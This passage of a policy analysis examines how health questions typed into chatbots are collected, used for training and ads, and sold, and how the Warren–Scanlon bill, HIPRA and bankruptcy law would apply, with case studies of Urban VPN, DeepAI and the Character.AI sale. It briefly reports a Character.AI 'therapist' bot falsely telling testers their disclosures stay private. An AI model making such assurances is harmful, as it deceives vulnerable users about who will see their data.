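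The draft doesn't specify who must be able to link a chat to a person. A cereal company that buys the metformin question may be unable to identify the woman who asked it, while a broker with her browsing history might do so easily. If the FTC considered only whether the seller could identify her, a seller with few other records could pass identifiable chats to a buyer with many. A safer test would be whether any likely recipient could identify the person using everything stored under the same code.

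The bill's definition of "data" also includes information that can be linked to a group of people who share an IP address. According to its Chrome listing, Urban VPN Proxy's protection features process users' IP addresses. If a company stored those addresses with the chats, the chats would probably count as "data" even if nobody could tell which member of a household had written them.

### Whether an extension collects "directly"

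Urban could argue, like a broker whose code runs inside a phone app, that it collects data directly from users and so falls outside the bill's definition of a broker. Its extension ran in users' browsers and copied their prompts as they sent them. Read literally, the bill would therefore let Urban sell those prompts to a cereal company for that company's own use.

The chatbot's replies fit the definition less well, because they came from the chatbot company and the extension intercepted them on the way to the user. Urban would argue that it copied them in the user's browser, with her permission. A court could avoid these distinctions by deciding that secret copying is not direct collection, but the bill's wording does not require that. The answer would be clearer under California's test, because a woman who installs a VPN is dealing with Urban about her internet connection, not her pregnancy.

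It is easier to judge whether the bill would cover the transfer to BiScience. Section 2(b) forbids anyone to provide health data to a data broker, with no exception for an affiliate or a parent company. BiScience would be a broker if it sold identifiable data obtained from others. Urban would then break the law by giving BiScience health chats, even if BiScience released only aggregated figures from them.

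BiScience might try to escape the ban by running the extensions itself and selling chats only to businesses that would not resell them. It could then claim that it had collected the chats directly and had not supplied any brokers. This would work only if it also stopped selling data from other sources, because section 2(a) bars brokers from selling anyone's health data.

An extension's owner could still become a broker by selling chats about other people, as a chatbot company could. For example, a nurse might paste a patient's chart into a chatbot, and the extension's owner might sell the copy. The bill's HIPAA exception would not cover that sale, because the owner is not handling the chart on the hospital's behalf.

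A marketing platform that buys chats and charges customers to search them fits the definition of a broker much more clearly. It did not collect the chats from the people who wrote them, and the definition includes a company that "provides access to" data for payment. Its best defense would be the exclusion for services in which sensitive personal data is not the product. That exclusion might protect a chart of how often chatbots mention a vitamin brand, but it would be hard to apply to a search box that returns women's questions about their pregnancies.

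### Whether a click counts as valid authorization

All these sellers could avoid the ban by obtaining a valid authorization, but Urban's consent prompt would not have qualified. An authorization must state the real purpose on the form itself. Koi says the prompt presented the monitoring as protection, while the marketing use was disclosed only in the privacy policy. People who already had the extension when Urban released the July update had not agreed to the copying at all.

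Companies often rely on a much weaker kind of consent. In August 2026 OpenAI asked a judge to dismiss a privacy suit, arguing that the plaintiff had accepted its terms of use and privacy policy, which say it may disclose prompts to third parties, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026). Even if that argument succeeds under current law, accepting such terms would not satisfy the bill's exception. Profound says its data is "opt-in," but that would not satisfy the exception either unless each person had signed a form with the required details.

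A nurse's consent to an extension could not authorize the sale of her patient's chart, and some extensions may not even have their user's consent. Microsoft found that AI-operated browsers had automatically downloaded chat-copying extensions without the user's explicit approval.

An extension maker could still write a form that met the requirements, and HIPAA's rules allow electronic signatures. Urban's form, for example, would have to state that the company would sell the user's conversations with ChatGPT, including her health questions, to BiScience for marketing until a stated date, and that she could revoke her permission. Few people looking for a free VPN would likely sign it. But Urban, like a chatbot company, might be able to make signing a condition of the service.

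## What chatbot companies do with health conversations

Users send their health questions straight to a chatbot company's servers, so the company doesn't need a browser extension to collect them. There is no publicly documented case of a major chatbot company selling these conversations to a data broker. But the big companies train their models on users' chats, and some use chats to choose which ads people see. The Warren–Scanlon bill would not restrict most of these uses.

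### Terms for personal accounts

The table compares five companies' consumer terms. The entries for OpenAI and Anthropic come mainly from OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) and *Health Privacy Notice* (2026), and from Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, which summarizes terms in force since July 8, 2026. Most entries for Google, Meta and Microsoft describe terms from May 2025. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford University study, compared those terms. It did not cover xAI, the maker of Grok. A dash marks a point missing from the study's tables.

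| Company | Training on chats | Special terms for health data | Advertising | Who else may see data | Statement on selling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, unless the user opts out | No training on linked medical records, but possible training on chats about them | On the Free and Go plans, but not in personal health chats | Vendors, and marketing partners that get identifiers but no chats | "We don't 'sell' Personal Data" |
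| Anthropic | Yes, unless the user opts out | A separate policy for Washington and states with similar laws | None | Apps the user connects, among others | "We don't sell your data" |
| Google | Yes, by default | — | Ads in AI Mode, its conversational search (2026) | Human reviewers, for some chats | Its chief executive wrote in 2019 that it would never sell personal information |
| Meta | Yes, with no clear way to opt out | Health chats not used to personalize ads (2026) | Other AI chats used to personalize ads (2026) | Contract workers, for some chats | Its chief executive told the Senate in 2018 that it does not sell data |
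| Microsoft | Yes, unless the user opts out | Sensitive personal data removed before training | — | — | — |

OpenAI lets users link records from a hospital or from Apple Health to ChatGPT. It promises not to train its main models on the linked records or use them to target ads. But it may train on a conversation about those records unless the user has turned training off. Suppose a woman links a blood test and asks whether an A1c (a measure of blood sugar) of 7.2 percent means she has diabetes. OpenAI would keep the lab report out of its training data but could include her question, which repeats the result.

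Linked records are only partly separate from the rest of ChatGPT. Under the November 2026 notice, conversations about linked records can create memories that ChatGPT uses in later chats if the user has memory turned on.

Anthropic used to train only on the chats of people who had agreed to it. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) reports that the company switched in 2025 to training on chats unless users opt out. It now keeps chats for five years if the user allows training and for 30 days otherwise, according to King and colleagues. Anthropic's *Consumer Health Data Privacy Policy* is stricter on paper. It says the company uses health data to improve its services "in an aggregated form," and does not mention training on individual conversations. Those terms override the general policy where the two conflict, but they are for residents of Washington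 and states with similar laws, who may therefore have better protection than users elsewhere.

Companies also revise their terms often. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Privacy Policy*, a page from an automated tracking service, lists five changes to OpenAI's US policy between May and September 2026. According to the tracker's summary, the September version still lets OpenAI train on chats unless the user opts out, and still lets it share limited data with marketing partners.

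### The Stanford study and King's testimony

King and colleagues read 28 documents from Amazon and the five companies in the table. They opened an account with each chatbot to find terms that the main privacy policies had left out. They needed six documents for OpenAI alone. They coded the terms by hand, mostly against California's privacy law, which requires a company to describe its data practices comprehensively.

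All six companies appeared to train on consumers' chats by default. The evidence is weakest for Amazon, whose written policies did not mention AI training, and comes from a notice inside its Nova chatbot. The companies generally did not train on business customers' chats by default. An office worker who uses her employer's ChatGPT account to ask about a rash therefore has more protection from training than she would on a personal account, although OpenAI's policy warns that her employer may be able to read the chat.

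Only Microsoft said that it removed names, phone numbers and sensitive personal data from chats before training on them. Removing these details can still leave revealing context. King and colleagues point out that a conversation can show that someone got HIV from injecting drugs, which a diagnosis on a form would not show.

People may also read the chats. Google told Gemini users not to enter confidential information that they wouldn't want a reviewer to see, but it is hard to ask about a miscarriage without doing so. Google kept reviewed chats for three years, disconnected from the user's account. Contract workers who reviewed chats for Meta told reporters that they routinely saw identifying information, and the reporters identified at least one user.

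The study describes what companies reserved the right to do in May 2025, which may differ from what they did. It is also inconsistent about Google, listing a way to opt out of training in one table but stating in the text that neither Google nor Meta offered a clear one.

King, the study's lead author, presented its findings to a House Energy and Commerce subcommittee on November 18, 2025, in *Safeguarding Data Privacy and Well-Being for AI Chatbot Users* (King, 2025). The full committee now has the House version of the Warren–Scanlon bill. King asked Congress to stop companies from training on users' chats by default and to make them remove whole chats about health from their training data. Her reason was that a model can memorize text and repeat it word for word. She said researchers had so far demonstrated this with text from the web, but that chats are far more personal.

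King also told the subcommittee to expect every chatbot company to consider advertising. OpenAI began testing ads less than three months later.

### Whether chatbot terms allow sales

9to5Mac wrote in its article on the bill, without giving an example, that chatbots often come with app terms that "allow data to be collated and sold." The claim is wrong about two of the best-known chatbots, since OpenAI and Anthropic say the opposite in their terms. It fits some lesser-known companies better, such as Urban, whose privacy policy disclosed the commercial use of chats its extensions had copied.

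A company that promises not to sell data can still pass it to others. OpenAI puts the word "sell" in quotation marks because state privacy laws define it. California law counts trading data for anything of value as a sale, and has a separate term, "sharing," for passing on data for targeted advertising. OpenAI acknowledges that it shares limited data in this sense. It also reserves the right to transfer users' data in a merger or bankruptcy, and to give third parties data from which it has removed identifying details.

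The lack of a documented sale is only moderately reassuring, since outsiders would rarely learn of one. Confidentiality terms, for example, kept Kim from naming the companies that offered her mental health data. But the large chatbot companies have good reasons not to sell. A secret sale would break a written promise, which the FTC could treat as deception, and a company would probably gain more by keeping the conversations for its own models and ads than by selling them to competitors.

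### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI started showing ads to some American users on February 9, 2026. Its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* said that ads could not appear near "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics." The company loosened that rule in April, when it stopped automatically blocking ads from conversations involving medical advice.

OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026), last updated on November 20, prohibit ads in conversations about a sensitive health condition that affects the user, a relative or a close friend. A pharmacy student who asks how metformin works might see an ad, while a woman who says she has just started taking it for diabetes should not. But if she asks only how metformin works, OpenAI may have no way to tell that she has diabetes.

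OpenAI also limits who can advertise. In the United States, it approves health advertisers case by case, in categories that include health insurance, hospitals, dietary supplements and medical tests. It rejects ads for diet pills, detox programs and experimental treatments.

SE Ranking, a company that sells ad-tracking tools, found ads on 28.69 percent of the commercial healthcare prompts it tried in ChatGPT in July 2026. Its figure for Google's AI Mode was 2.64 percent. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* warns against drawing strong conclusions from the difference, because the two tests used different prompts on different dates. Because the prompts were commercial queries rather than accounts of anyone's illness, the result does not show that OpenAI broke its own rule.

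That rule covers where an ad appears, but OpenAI is less clear about which conversations it uses to choose the ad. According to its help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, OpenAI can draw on past chats and saved memories when a user has ad personalization turned on. Suppose a woman discusses her pregnancy on Monday and sees no ads, then asks for a casserole recipe on Thursday and sees one. OpenAI does not expressly rule out using Monday's chat to select Thursday's ad.

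OpenAI also says it does not process sensitive data to infer characteristics about users, and it promises not to target ads using linked medical records. These statements help her somewhat, but OpenAI does not say whether the promise about ads extends to memories that ChatGPT formed while discussing the records. She can avoid the problem by turning off personalization, paying for a plan without ads, or accepting fewer messages on the free plan.

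OpenAI says advertisers see only totals, such as views and clicks, and never the chats. But advertisers can suggest the kinds of conversation in which their ads should appear, so one that asked for conversations about vision problems could guess why someone had clicked its ad. The ban on ads in personal health chats reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

OpenAI may also receive information from advertisers about what users have bought, and uses it to measure whether ads work. In March 2026 Criteo became the first advertising technology company to join the ChatGPT pilot, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI's privacy policy now lets advertisers send purchase data*. Criteo was also one of the companies that received data from GoodRx.

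### Meta's use of AI chats and Google's drug rule

Meta uses conversations with its chatbot to target ads across its other services. Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI* reported in August 2026 that these include some conversations through its smart glasses. Someone who asks Meta AI about hiking trails might later see ads for boots on Instagram. Meta says it does not use chats about health, politics or religion to target ads.

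Meta's promise about health conversations is clearer than OpenAI's because it covers how the company chooses ads as well as where they appear. How much this protects users depends on what Meta counts as a conversation about health. For example, someone with diabetes might ask for a month of low-sugar dinners without mentioning the disease. Meta has also begun offering an "Incognito Chat" mode, in which it says it stores nothing.

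Google's *Restricted drug terms in personalized advertising* classes prescription drugs as a sensitive interest category, with an exception for content aimed at health professionals in some countries. The rule applies to advertisers, so Google could still use a question about a drug to improve its models.

### Ads matched to a child's health questions on DeepAI

Smaller chatbots may be much less careful. The Capitol Forum's *DeepAI Chatbot Displaying Unauthorized Amazon Ads* (2026) describes a test of DeepAI, a free service that had over 12 million site visits in a month. Between March 12 and 17, a reporter posing as a 12-year-old entered 52 prompts about health, religion, immigration status and other sensitive subjects, and ads appeared after 45 of them.

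When the supposed child asked for help with depression, DeepAI showed an ad for a $39.99 meditation course that promised to end clinical depression. The course had one previous student, and its teacher claimed to have been a healer since the time of Lemuria, a mythical lost continent. DeepAI also showed an ad after a prompt about a positive pregnancy test, but not after a prompt from a self-described leukemia patient.

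DeepAI's founder, Kevin Baragona, said the ads matched so closely because software wrote them in near real time from the user's prompt and the product on offer. He said DeepAI did not share users' messages with the brands. It remains unclear who placed the ads. Baragona said that DeepAI worked with two advertising companies, Koah and Thrad, and that the examples he saw had not come from Thrad. Koah denied serving them. Amazon said third parties had misused its links to create the ads for its Audible service.

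The test is strong evidence that DeepAI let ads appear after a child's health questions, but it cannot show whether any other company received the questions. DeepAI's privacy policy allows outside advertisers to use cookies and device identifiers to collect information about how people use the site. In February, Thrad had also announced a partnership that would let automated bidders compete for DeepAI's ad space.

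### Tracking code and OpenAI's marketing partners

OpenAI also sends data to social networks and large advertising platforms so that it can advertise itself on other companies' sites. Its help page about this marketing lists cookie IDs, IP addresses and hashed email addresses or phone numbers. Hashing replaces each email address or phone number with a code, but a social network can still match the code to a user's account. OpenAI also tells partners whether a user signed up for ChatGPT or visited a page about one of its products.

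OpenAI says it does not send these partners conversations or uploaded files. Users can opt out, but WIRED found the setting on by default for free users, according to askhoma's repost, *OpenAI Enables Marketing Cookies by Default for Free ChatGPT Users*.

Other chatbots disclose more. Bekos and colleagues found nine whose websites sent users' prompts word for word to outside trackers. The law on such disclosures is unsettled. In the privacy suit that OpenAI asked a judge to dismiss in August 2026, the company relied on terms that let it disclose prompts to third parties. That permission is much broader than its statements about marketing partners suggest.

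### Whether an advertising platform is a data broker

The bill does not restrict internal uses of data, so it would not stop OpenAI from training on a question about pregnancy or Meta from using an AI chat to choose an ad. Congress would have to pass a separate law to adopt King's proposal on training.

An advertising platform would probably not be a data broker if it kept information about individuals to itself. When OpenAI tells a hospital that 4,000 people saw its ad, the hospital learns nothing about any one of them. Advertisers also send OpenAI purchase data, which it does not collect directly from its users, but it would become a broker only if it made that data available to another company in return for something of value. Section 2(b) bars sales and other transfers to brokers, so it would not stop a pharmacy from telling OpenAI that a user had bought prenatal vitamins.

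An advertising exchange is more likely to qualify. Suppose a small chatbot company sends an exchange a user's device ID with the label "pregnancy," and the exchange passes both to 50 bidders for a fee. The exchange meets the definition in the U.S. House draft because it is making available data that it did not collect directly from the user. The chatbot company would violate section 2(b) by sending the data, and the exchange would violate section 2(a) by passing it on.

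The exchange's best defense would be that it sells ad space, and so qualifies for the exclusion for a service in which sensitive personal data, or access to it, "is not the product." The FTC could answer that bidders pay more for the space because they know who will see the ad, and that all 50 received her data although only one bought the space. Congress could settle the dispute by stating that the exclusion does not cover data sent to bidders.

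The bill is also harder to apply to large companies such as Google, which run advertising exchanges alongside many other services. If running an exchange made Google a broker, section 2(b) could forbid a chatbot site from sending prompts to any Google tracking tool, even one that only counted visitors. Google would argue that the words "to the extent" in the bill's exclusions require a court to judge each service separately. The bill's effect on GoodRx's uploads to Google could depend on the same argument.

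OpenAI's own marketing might violate the bill, even though the company sends no chats to advertising platforms. The IP addresses it shares may count as location data, and a visit to a page about ChatGPT's health features might count as an inquiry about a health service. If one of the platforms were a broker, OpenAI could violate section 2(b) by sending it either one, whether or not anyone paid.

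## The sale of Character.AI and its users' chats

A chatbot company that has kept its promise not to sell users' conversations may still sell them all if it goes bankrupt. Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot service Character.AI, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating under court supervision while it reorganizes or sells its assets. By December 2, the company had chosen a buyer for the service and its adult users' chat histories.

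On Character.AI, people talk with chatbots that play fictional characters. The service has 12 million monthly users, who typically spend two hours a day on it, according to a court filing cited in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026). At least seven families have sued the company, alleging that its chatbots led to suicides or other mental health harm, and the lawsuits hastened its financial decline.

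### What users told the "therapist" and "physician" characters

Some users told "therapist" and "physician" characters about self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026). The company links each chat to the user's profile and IP address, and it gave risk scores to users it flagged. People talk with a character for weeks or months, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026), and a history that long reveals much more than one question about metformin.

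Many users had reason to think the conversations were confidential. *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) quotes a chatbot posing as a therapist, which told two consumer groups testing it, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." HIPAA does not protect these chats, because a character that calls itself a physician is not a health care provider. The Warren–Scanlon bill would treat a message about bulimia as health data. It would also cover a risk score that reflected signs of self-harm, because it includes conditions that a company infers.

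### From the bankruptcy filing to the auction

In October, the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions for any sale. The company's draft contract for bidders, filed in early November, included none of them, according to *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026).

On November 14, Character.AI chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had existed for one day, as its opening bidder. The bidder offered $10 million in cash and agreed to take on some of the company's debts. Character.AI asked the court to keep the bidder's backer secret, saying that disclosure could expose its investment strategy (Hong, 2026, *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*). Judge Brendan Shannon approved the bidder on November 24 on condition that the company name the backer, which was Octave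 Advisors, a New York investment firm (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*).

Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, found that the signed contract required a court order letting the chats move without anyone's further consent. Character.AI's promises in the contract about user consent and age checks expired when the sale closed, and the buyer accepted no privacy rules for the period afterward.

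Forty-two attorneys general from both parties, representing 41 states and the District of Columbia, objected on November 23. They pointed out that the buyer could ignore requests to delete data, hand the chats to a related company or sell them again. They also argued that state law barred the company from selling chats that contained sensitive data or that users had written as minors, and they wanted any sale to exclude those chats.

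Character.AI held its auction in early December, and Smirks and Pangs won with a bid of more than $32 million. The cash portion was $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The bid comes to about $1.50 for each of the 21 million US accounts, though it also pays for the brand, the apps and the AI models. Disney separately agreed to pay $20 million for some legal claims and a license to some of the company's technology. Both deals need the court's approval, and the judge scheduled a hearing for December 7 and 8.

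Character.AI wrote in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that the "transaction is not a sale of user data to a data buyer." It said user information would move with the platform so that people could keep their accounts, characters and chat histories. It also said the buyer would not receive the accounts of users under 18 or their associated data.

The exclusion of minors is a real concession, since more than 2.1 million of the US accounts are registered to them, but it may still fall short of what the states asked for. A girl who was 16 when she told a character in 2024 that she was cutting herself is now 18, and her chats could be sold because the company has promised to withhold only the accounts of people under 18. Children who gave a false birth date may also be recorded as adults. The buyer is also getting the AI models, which may have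 been trained on minors' chats even if the chats are withheld.

### Personal data as a bankrupt company's property

Section 363 of the federal Bankruptcy Code lets a bankrupt company sell its property, including customer data, with the court's approval and usually free of earlier claims on it. TechSpot describes Character.AI's user data as the main asset left for creditors after Disney had taken engineers and some of the technology.

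Congress added a bankruptcy rule for personal data in 2005. In 2000, the online toy store Toysmart tried to sell its customer list in bankruptcy after promising never to share it, and the FTC sued. A Disney subsidiary paid $50,000 to have the list destroyed.

The rule depends on the company's privacy policy. If the policy in force on the day of the bankruptcy filing prohibits giving personal information to outsiders, the company must either find a sale that is consistent with the policy or ask the judge to approve one that isn't. Before approving a sale that conflicts with the policy, the judge must hold a hearing, have a consumer privacy ombudsman appointed, and find that nobody has shown that the sale would violate other laws. If the policy allows the transfer, none of these steps is required.

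A company can improve its position by rewriting its policy before it files for bankruptcy. Character.AI updated its policy on July 1, 2026, while it was "actively seeking to sell its assets," according to the U.S. Trustee, the Justice Department office that oversees bankruptcies. The office asked the company to disclose earlier versions and show how it had told users about the changes.

The office called the current policy "ambiguous." Character.AI told users in the policy that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration," but reserved the right to transfer their data if someone bought the company. The states rely on the first statement and the company on the second. Courts generally let a specific clause prevail over a general one, which favors the company. But a user whose chatbot assured her that nothing would leave the conversation can fairly complain that the company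 deceived her, whatever the policy allowed.

The ombudsman is an independent expert who studies the policy, what consumers stand to lose and how the court could limit the harm, but the judge does not have to follow the advice. On October 30, Judge Shannon encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman but did not require one, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026), a summary by the news site anoni.net. A month later, North Carolina's attorney general announced that the court had ordered an ombudsman to report before any sale, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026).

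The 2005 rule also suits customer lists better than chats. It defines personal information as names, addresses, phone numbers and similar details, plus other information about a customer that would let someone identify or contact her. A company could argue that a message about bulimia falls outside this definition once the account details are removed. That argument is weak for a conversation that runs for months, but a judge would have to decide how much of the conversation identifies its author.

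### The 23andMe sale

The genetic testing company 23andMe held the data of about 15 million customers when it filed for bankruptcy in March 2025. FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson wrote to the U.S. Trustee that any buyer should agree to be bound by the company's privacy promises. In June a group of states filed *The States' Objection to the Debtors' Proposed Sale of Customers' Assets* (2025). Later that month the judge approved a $305 million sale to TTAM Research Institute, a nonprofit led by 23andMe's co-founder Anne Wojcicki, although a few states, including California, still objected.

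23andMe's customers got more protection than Character.AI's users had been offered by early December. An ombudsman reviewed the 23andMe sale, and TTAM promised to keep the existing privacy policy and let customers delete their data. Character.AI's announcement says Smirks and Pangs is "committed to maintaining" high privacy standards, but a press statement is much harder to enforce than a court order. Judge Shannon could make the commitments easier to enforce by writing them into his approval. The states in the 23andMe case also had a legal advantage, because several of them had laws specifically about genetic data.

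### Whether the Warren–Scanlon bill would stop the sale

The sale would probably be lawful under the bill. Section 2(b) forbids giving health data to a data broker, which is roughly a company that is paid to pass on data it did not collect from the people concerned. Smirks and Pangs says it will run the service, which would probably not make it a broker. Section 2(a) bans sales by brokers, but it would not usually apply to Character.AI because users typed the chats into its own app.

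The bill would matter more after the acquisition closed. If the new owner then sold a life insurer a woman's 2024 chat about anorexia, the sale would be illegal. Character.AI collected that chat, so the new owner would be selling data it had not collected itself, which would make it a broker. The new owner could generally sell the insurer a chat she typed in 2027, because it would have collected that chat directly.

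The new owner would reply that it had taken over Character.AI's whole business, including its direct relationship with users. This argument would be stronger if the new owner had bought the company's shares, because the chats would still be held by the company that collected them.

The bill would arguably forbid the sale itself. Smirks and Pangs is a new company with no record of running anything, and its November contract did not bar it from reselling the chats. If the FTC could show that the company had bought the chats to resell them, the agency could argue that the company was a broker from the start. But the definition of a broker depends on what a company does, and Smirks and Pangs, formed in November, has not yet sold anyone's data. The judge would have to approve or reject the sale before anyone could know whether the company would act as a broker.

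Opponents could also argue that selling chats about other people, such as a user's brother who overdosed, makes Character.AI itself a broker. The company's best defense would be the exclusion for services in which sensitive data is not itself the product. That defense is fairly convincing if the buyer keeps the app running, but would be much less so if the buyer closed the app and kept the chats.

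The bill would clearly help if a data broker won such an auction, because Section 2(b) would make the sale illegal and the judge would have to take that into account. The Consumer Federation of America warned that brokers and advertising technology firms could exploit Character.AI's chats, according to Rijo (2026), in *What the therapist bot heard*.

An AI developer may want a company's data without taking over its business. Smalley reports that Google offered the bankrupt Spirit Airlines $10 million for employees' personal data to train models. Google has no plan to run the airline. If the files included notes about sick leave, they would contain health data, but the bill would allow the sale unless Google's advertising business made it a broker.

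### What a rule for these sales would need

Banning every transfer of health data to a new owner would go too far. Users would lose chat histories that many of them value, and creditors, who may include families suing the company, would recover less. A better model is HIPAA, which lets a hospital sell its patient records along with the hospital without asking each patient, but only to a buyer that HIPAA already covers or will cover after the sale, so the buyer owes patients the same duties as the seller did.

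Congress would have to write those duties for chatbots, because HIPAA does not apply to the seller. The buyer should at least have to keep the promises that applied when a user wrote her chats, even if the seller later loosened its policy. It should also need a valid authorization before selling the chats or using them for a new purpose. Users would need notice and enough time to delete their histories before the transfer.

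Sydney Saubestre, a policy analyst at the Center for Democracy and Technology, would go further and require users to opt in to the sale of their data. Most people ignore emails from a service they have stopped using, so the buyer would lose a large part of the chat archive. The buyer could ask active users for consent the next time they logged in, and delete the chats of anyone who had not agreed within a year. This would keep the service running for active users, but creditors would receive somewhat less money.

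The rule would also have to change bankruptcy law. Congress could require an ombudsman whenever health data is for sale, regardless of the seller's privacy policy, and prohibit judges from releasing a buyer from its privacy duties. The rule should cover sales of a company's shares as well as its assets, because a seller could otherwise put the chats in a subsidiary and sell the subsidiary's shares.

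## Two other bills in Congress: HIPRA and the People-First Chatbot Act

The Warren–Scanlon bill generally allows a chatbot company to sell a user's health questions directly to a life insurer. Two other bills in Congress would restrict such sales. The Health Information Privacy Reform Act, or HIPRA, would put health apps and similar companies under rules like HIPAA's. It has a Republican sponsor and unanimous support from a Senate committee. The People-First Chatbot Act, from two House Democrats, covers only chatbots but protects conversations on any subject.

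### What HIPRA counts as health information

Senator Bill Cassidy of Louisiana, a physician who chairs the Senate health committee, introduced HIPRA as S. 3097 in November 2025. The committee approved a rewritten version 22 to 0 on July 30, 2026. Cassidy reported the new text to the full Senate on August 4, according to the official record of the U.S. Senate's *Health Information Privacy Reform Act* (2026). The law firm Alston & Bird's *HIPRA Advances Out of Senate HELP Committee* (2026) calls the rewrite substantial, with six main sections instead of nine.

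HIPRA would bind "regulated entities". The original text, the U.S. Senate's *Health Information Privacy Reform Act* (2025), defines these as people or companies that decide why and how to process health information, except those HIPAA already binds. Digital Health Insights' *What's next for the Senate bill* (2026) lists wearable makers, app developers, data brokers and doctors who never bill insurance. A consumer chatbot company would almost certainly qualify too.

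This approach avoids the argument over whether a company collected data "directly". Urban, whose browser extensions copied people's chats, would be a regulated entity because it decided what to copy and what to do with it. Its affiliate BiScience would be one too. HIPRA also has a separate category for service providers, such as cloud hosts, which the Warren–Scanlon bill might accidentally treat as data brokers.

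HIPRA protects information that could reasonably identify a person and that relates to their health, their care or payment for it, even if no doctor or insurer ever handled it. The committee added precise location data that "could reasonably indicate an attempt" to get a health service or supply, according to *The Senate Rewrote HIPRA* (Budhraja, 2026), an article for the health data company Sahha that quotes the reported text. This would include a record of a phone spending an hour in an addiction clinic, but usually not a record of a woman's trips between her home, her office and a coffee shop over a week, which the Warren–Scanlon bill would cover.

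HIPRA's definition also covers questions less clearly than the Warren–Scanlon bill's does. If someone asks a chatbot only what metformin is, the company could argue that the question doesn't relate to any particular person's health. HHS could settle this in its rules.

### Written authorization and deletion

Under HIPRA, companies would need a person's written authorization, which the person could later revoke, to sell, license or transfer their health information or use it for marketing. The rule would apply whoever the buyer was, so a chatbot company could not sell a user's question about pregnancy to a life insurer without the user's permission. HIPRA would very likely also have covered BetterHelp's sharing of users' health information with Facebook, which the Warren–Scanlon bill might allow.

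The marketing rule could also restrict ads inside a chatbot. HIPAA generally treats a message that encourages someone to buy a product as marketing. If HHS used the same definition, a company would need a woman's written permission before using her question about pregnancy to show her an ad for prenatal vitamins, even if the vitamin maker never learned her name.

If the rule on transfers is read literally, a buyer of Character.AI could receive users' health chats only with each user's permission. HHS might prefer an exception like the one HIPAA makes for the sale of a hospital. The chatbot could then keep running after a sale, but the buyer still couldn't freely resell the chats.

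Alston & Bird note that HIPRA would also not cover information already regulated under the Gramm–Leach–Bliley Act, a federal financial privacy law. That law applies to life insurers, so an insurer that obtained a health chat with the user's permission might not have to protect it under HIPRA.

HIPRA would also make it harder to sell chats as anonymous data. HIPAA now offers two ways to remove identifying details from a record. Under the "safe harbor" method, a company deletes 18 kinds of identifier, such as names and exact dates. Under the other, an expert must determine that the risk of identifying anyone is very small. HIPRA would require at least the expert method, which suits chats better because a list of identifiers might miss details that a competent expert should catch, such as a user describing herself as the only female firefighter in her county. The bill would also ban companies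 from trying to identify the people in the remaining data.

People could see, correct and move the health information a company held about them, and have it deleted within 30 days. Even without a request, a company could keep the information only as long as reasonably necessary, with exceptions for purposes such as fraud prevention and supervised research. The Warren–Scanlon bill has no such limit and provides for deletion only through a lawsuit.

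### Government buyers

HIPRA would bar companies from selling or giving health information to any level of government unless compelled by a warrant, subpoena, court order or similar legal process. Budhraja notes that HIPAA has no equivalent ban. This part of the bill is written to apply directly to companies, so it may not have to wait for HHS to write rules.

HIPRA would ban a weather app from selling police a list of phones at an abortion clinic, which the Warren–Scanlon bill would allow. The Warren–Scanlon bill would stop data brokers from selling police the location of phones at a protest or a mosque, but HIPRA would not.

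A subpoena is easier to get than a warrant and often needs no judge's approval in advance. HIPRA would also bar HHS from writing rules that allow disclosures for investigations of people who seek or provide health care. It is unclear how that protection would work if a prosecutor already had a subpoena for a woman's chats about abortion.

The 2025 text's definition of a regulated entity excludes companies that handle data on a government's behalf, which is another possible loophole. If that exclusion became law, a broker under contract to a police department might argue that the ban did not apply to it.

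### Rules for data in AI models

HIPAA's "minimum necessary" standard generally limits an organization to the health information it needs for a particular purpose. A billing clerk should not read a patient's therapy notes to collect payment for an X-ray. HIPRA would give HHS one year to issue rules on how this standard applies to information that companies use to "train, develop, validate, modify, or operate" an AI model. HHS would have to coordinate with the Food and Drug Administration and the federal office for health information technology, and review the rules at least every three years. The 2025 version asked only for nonbinding guidance.

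Budhraja considers "operate" the most important of the five verbs because it covers a model while people are using it. Suppose a woman tells a chatbot in March about her miscarriage, then asks it in November about a sore knee. A rule on operation could stop the chatbot from using the March conversation to answer her, while a rule on training could make the company remove her employer and town from that conversation before using it to improve a model.

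However, HIPRA would not ban training on health chats, and HHS would decide how strict the limits were. A chatbot company would argue that its models need to train on many real health questions to answer such questions well. HIPAA's standard also exempts uses that a patient has authorized in writing. If HHS kept that exception, a company could escape the limits by persuading users to sign a form.

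### The notice that the committee removed

The 2025 bill would have required apps to warn patients before receiving records that the patients had asked a hospital to send. The warning had to explain in plain language that HIPAA would no longer protect the records and say who else might receive them. Apps would also have needed the patient's consent to sell the records. Technology that generates "wellness data", such as step counts, would have had to provide a second notice and a chance to opt out. Both duties would have begun a year after enactment without waiting for HHS rules.

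The committee removed both notices and a planned study of whether to pay patients for sharing their data. Losing the consent requirement matters little, because the new text requires written authorization for any sale. Losing the first warning is more serious because of HHS's November 2026 rule on sending records to apps. HHS could require similar wording in the privacy notices that HIPRA calls for, but people seldom read those notices.

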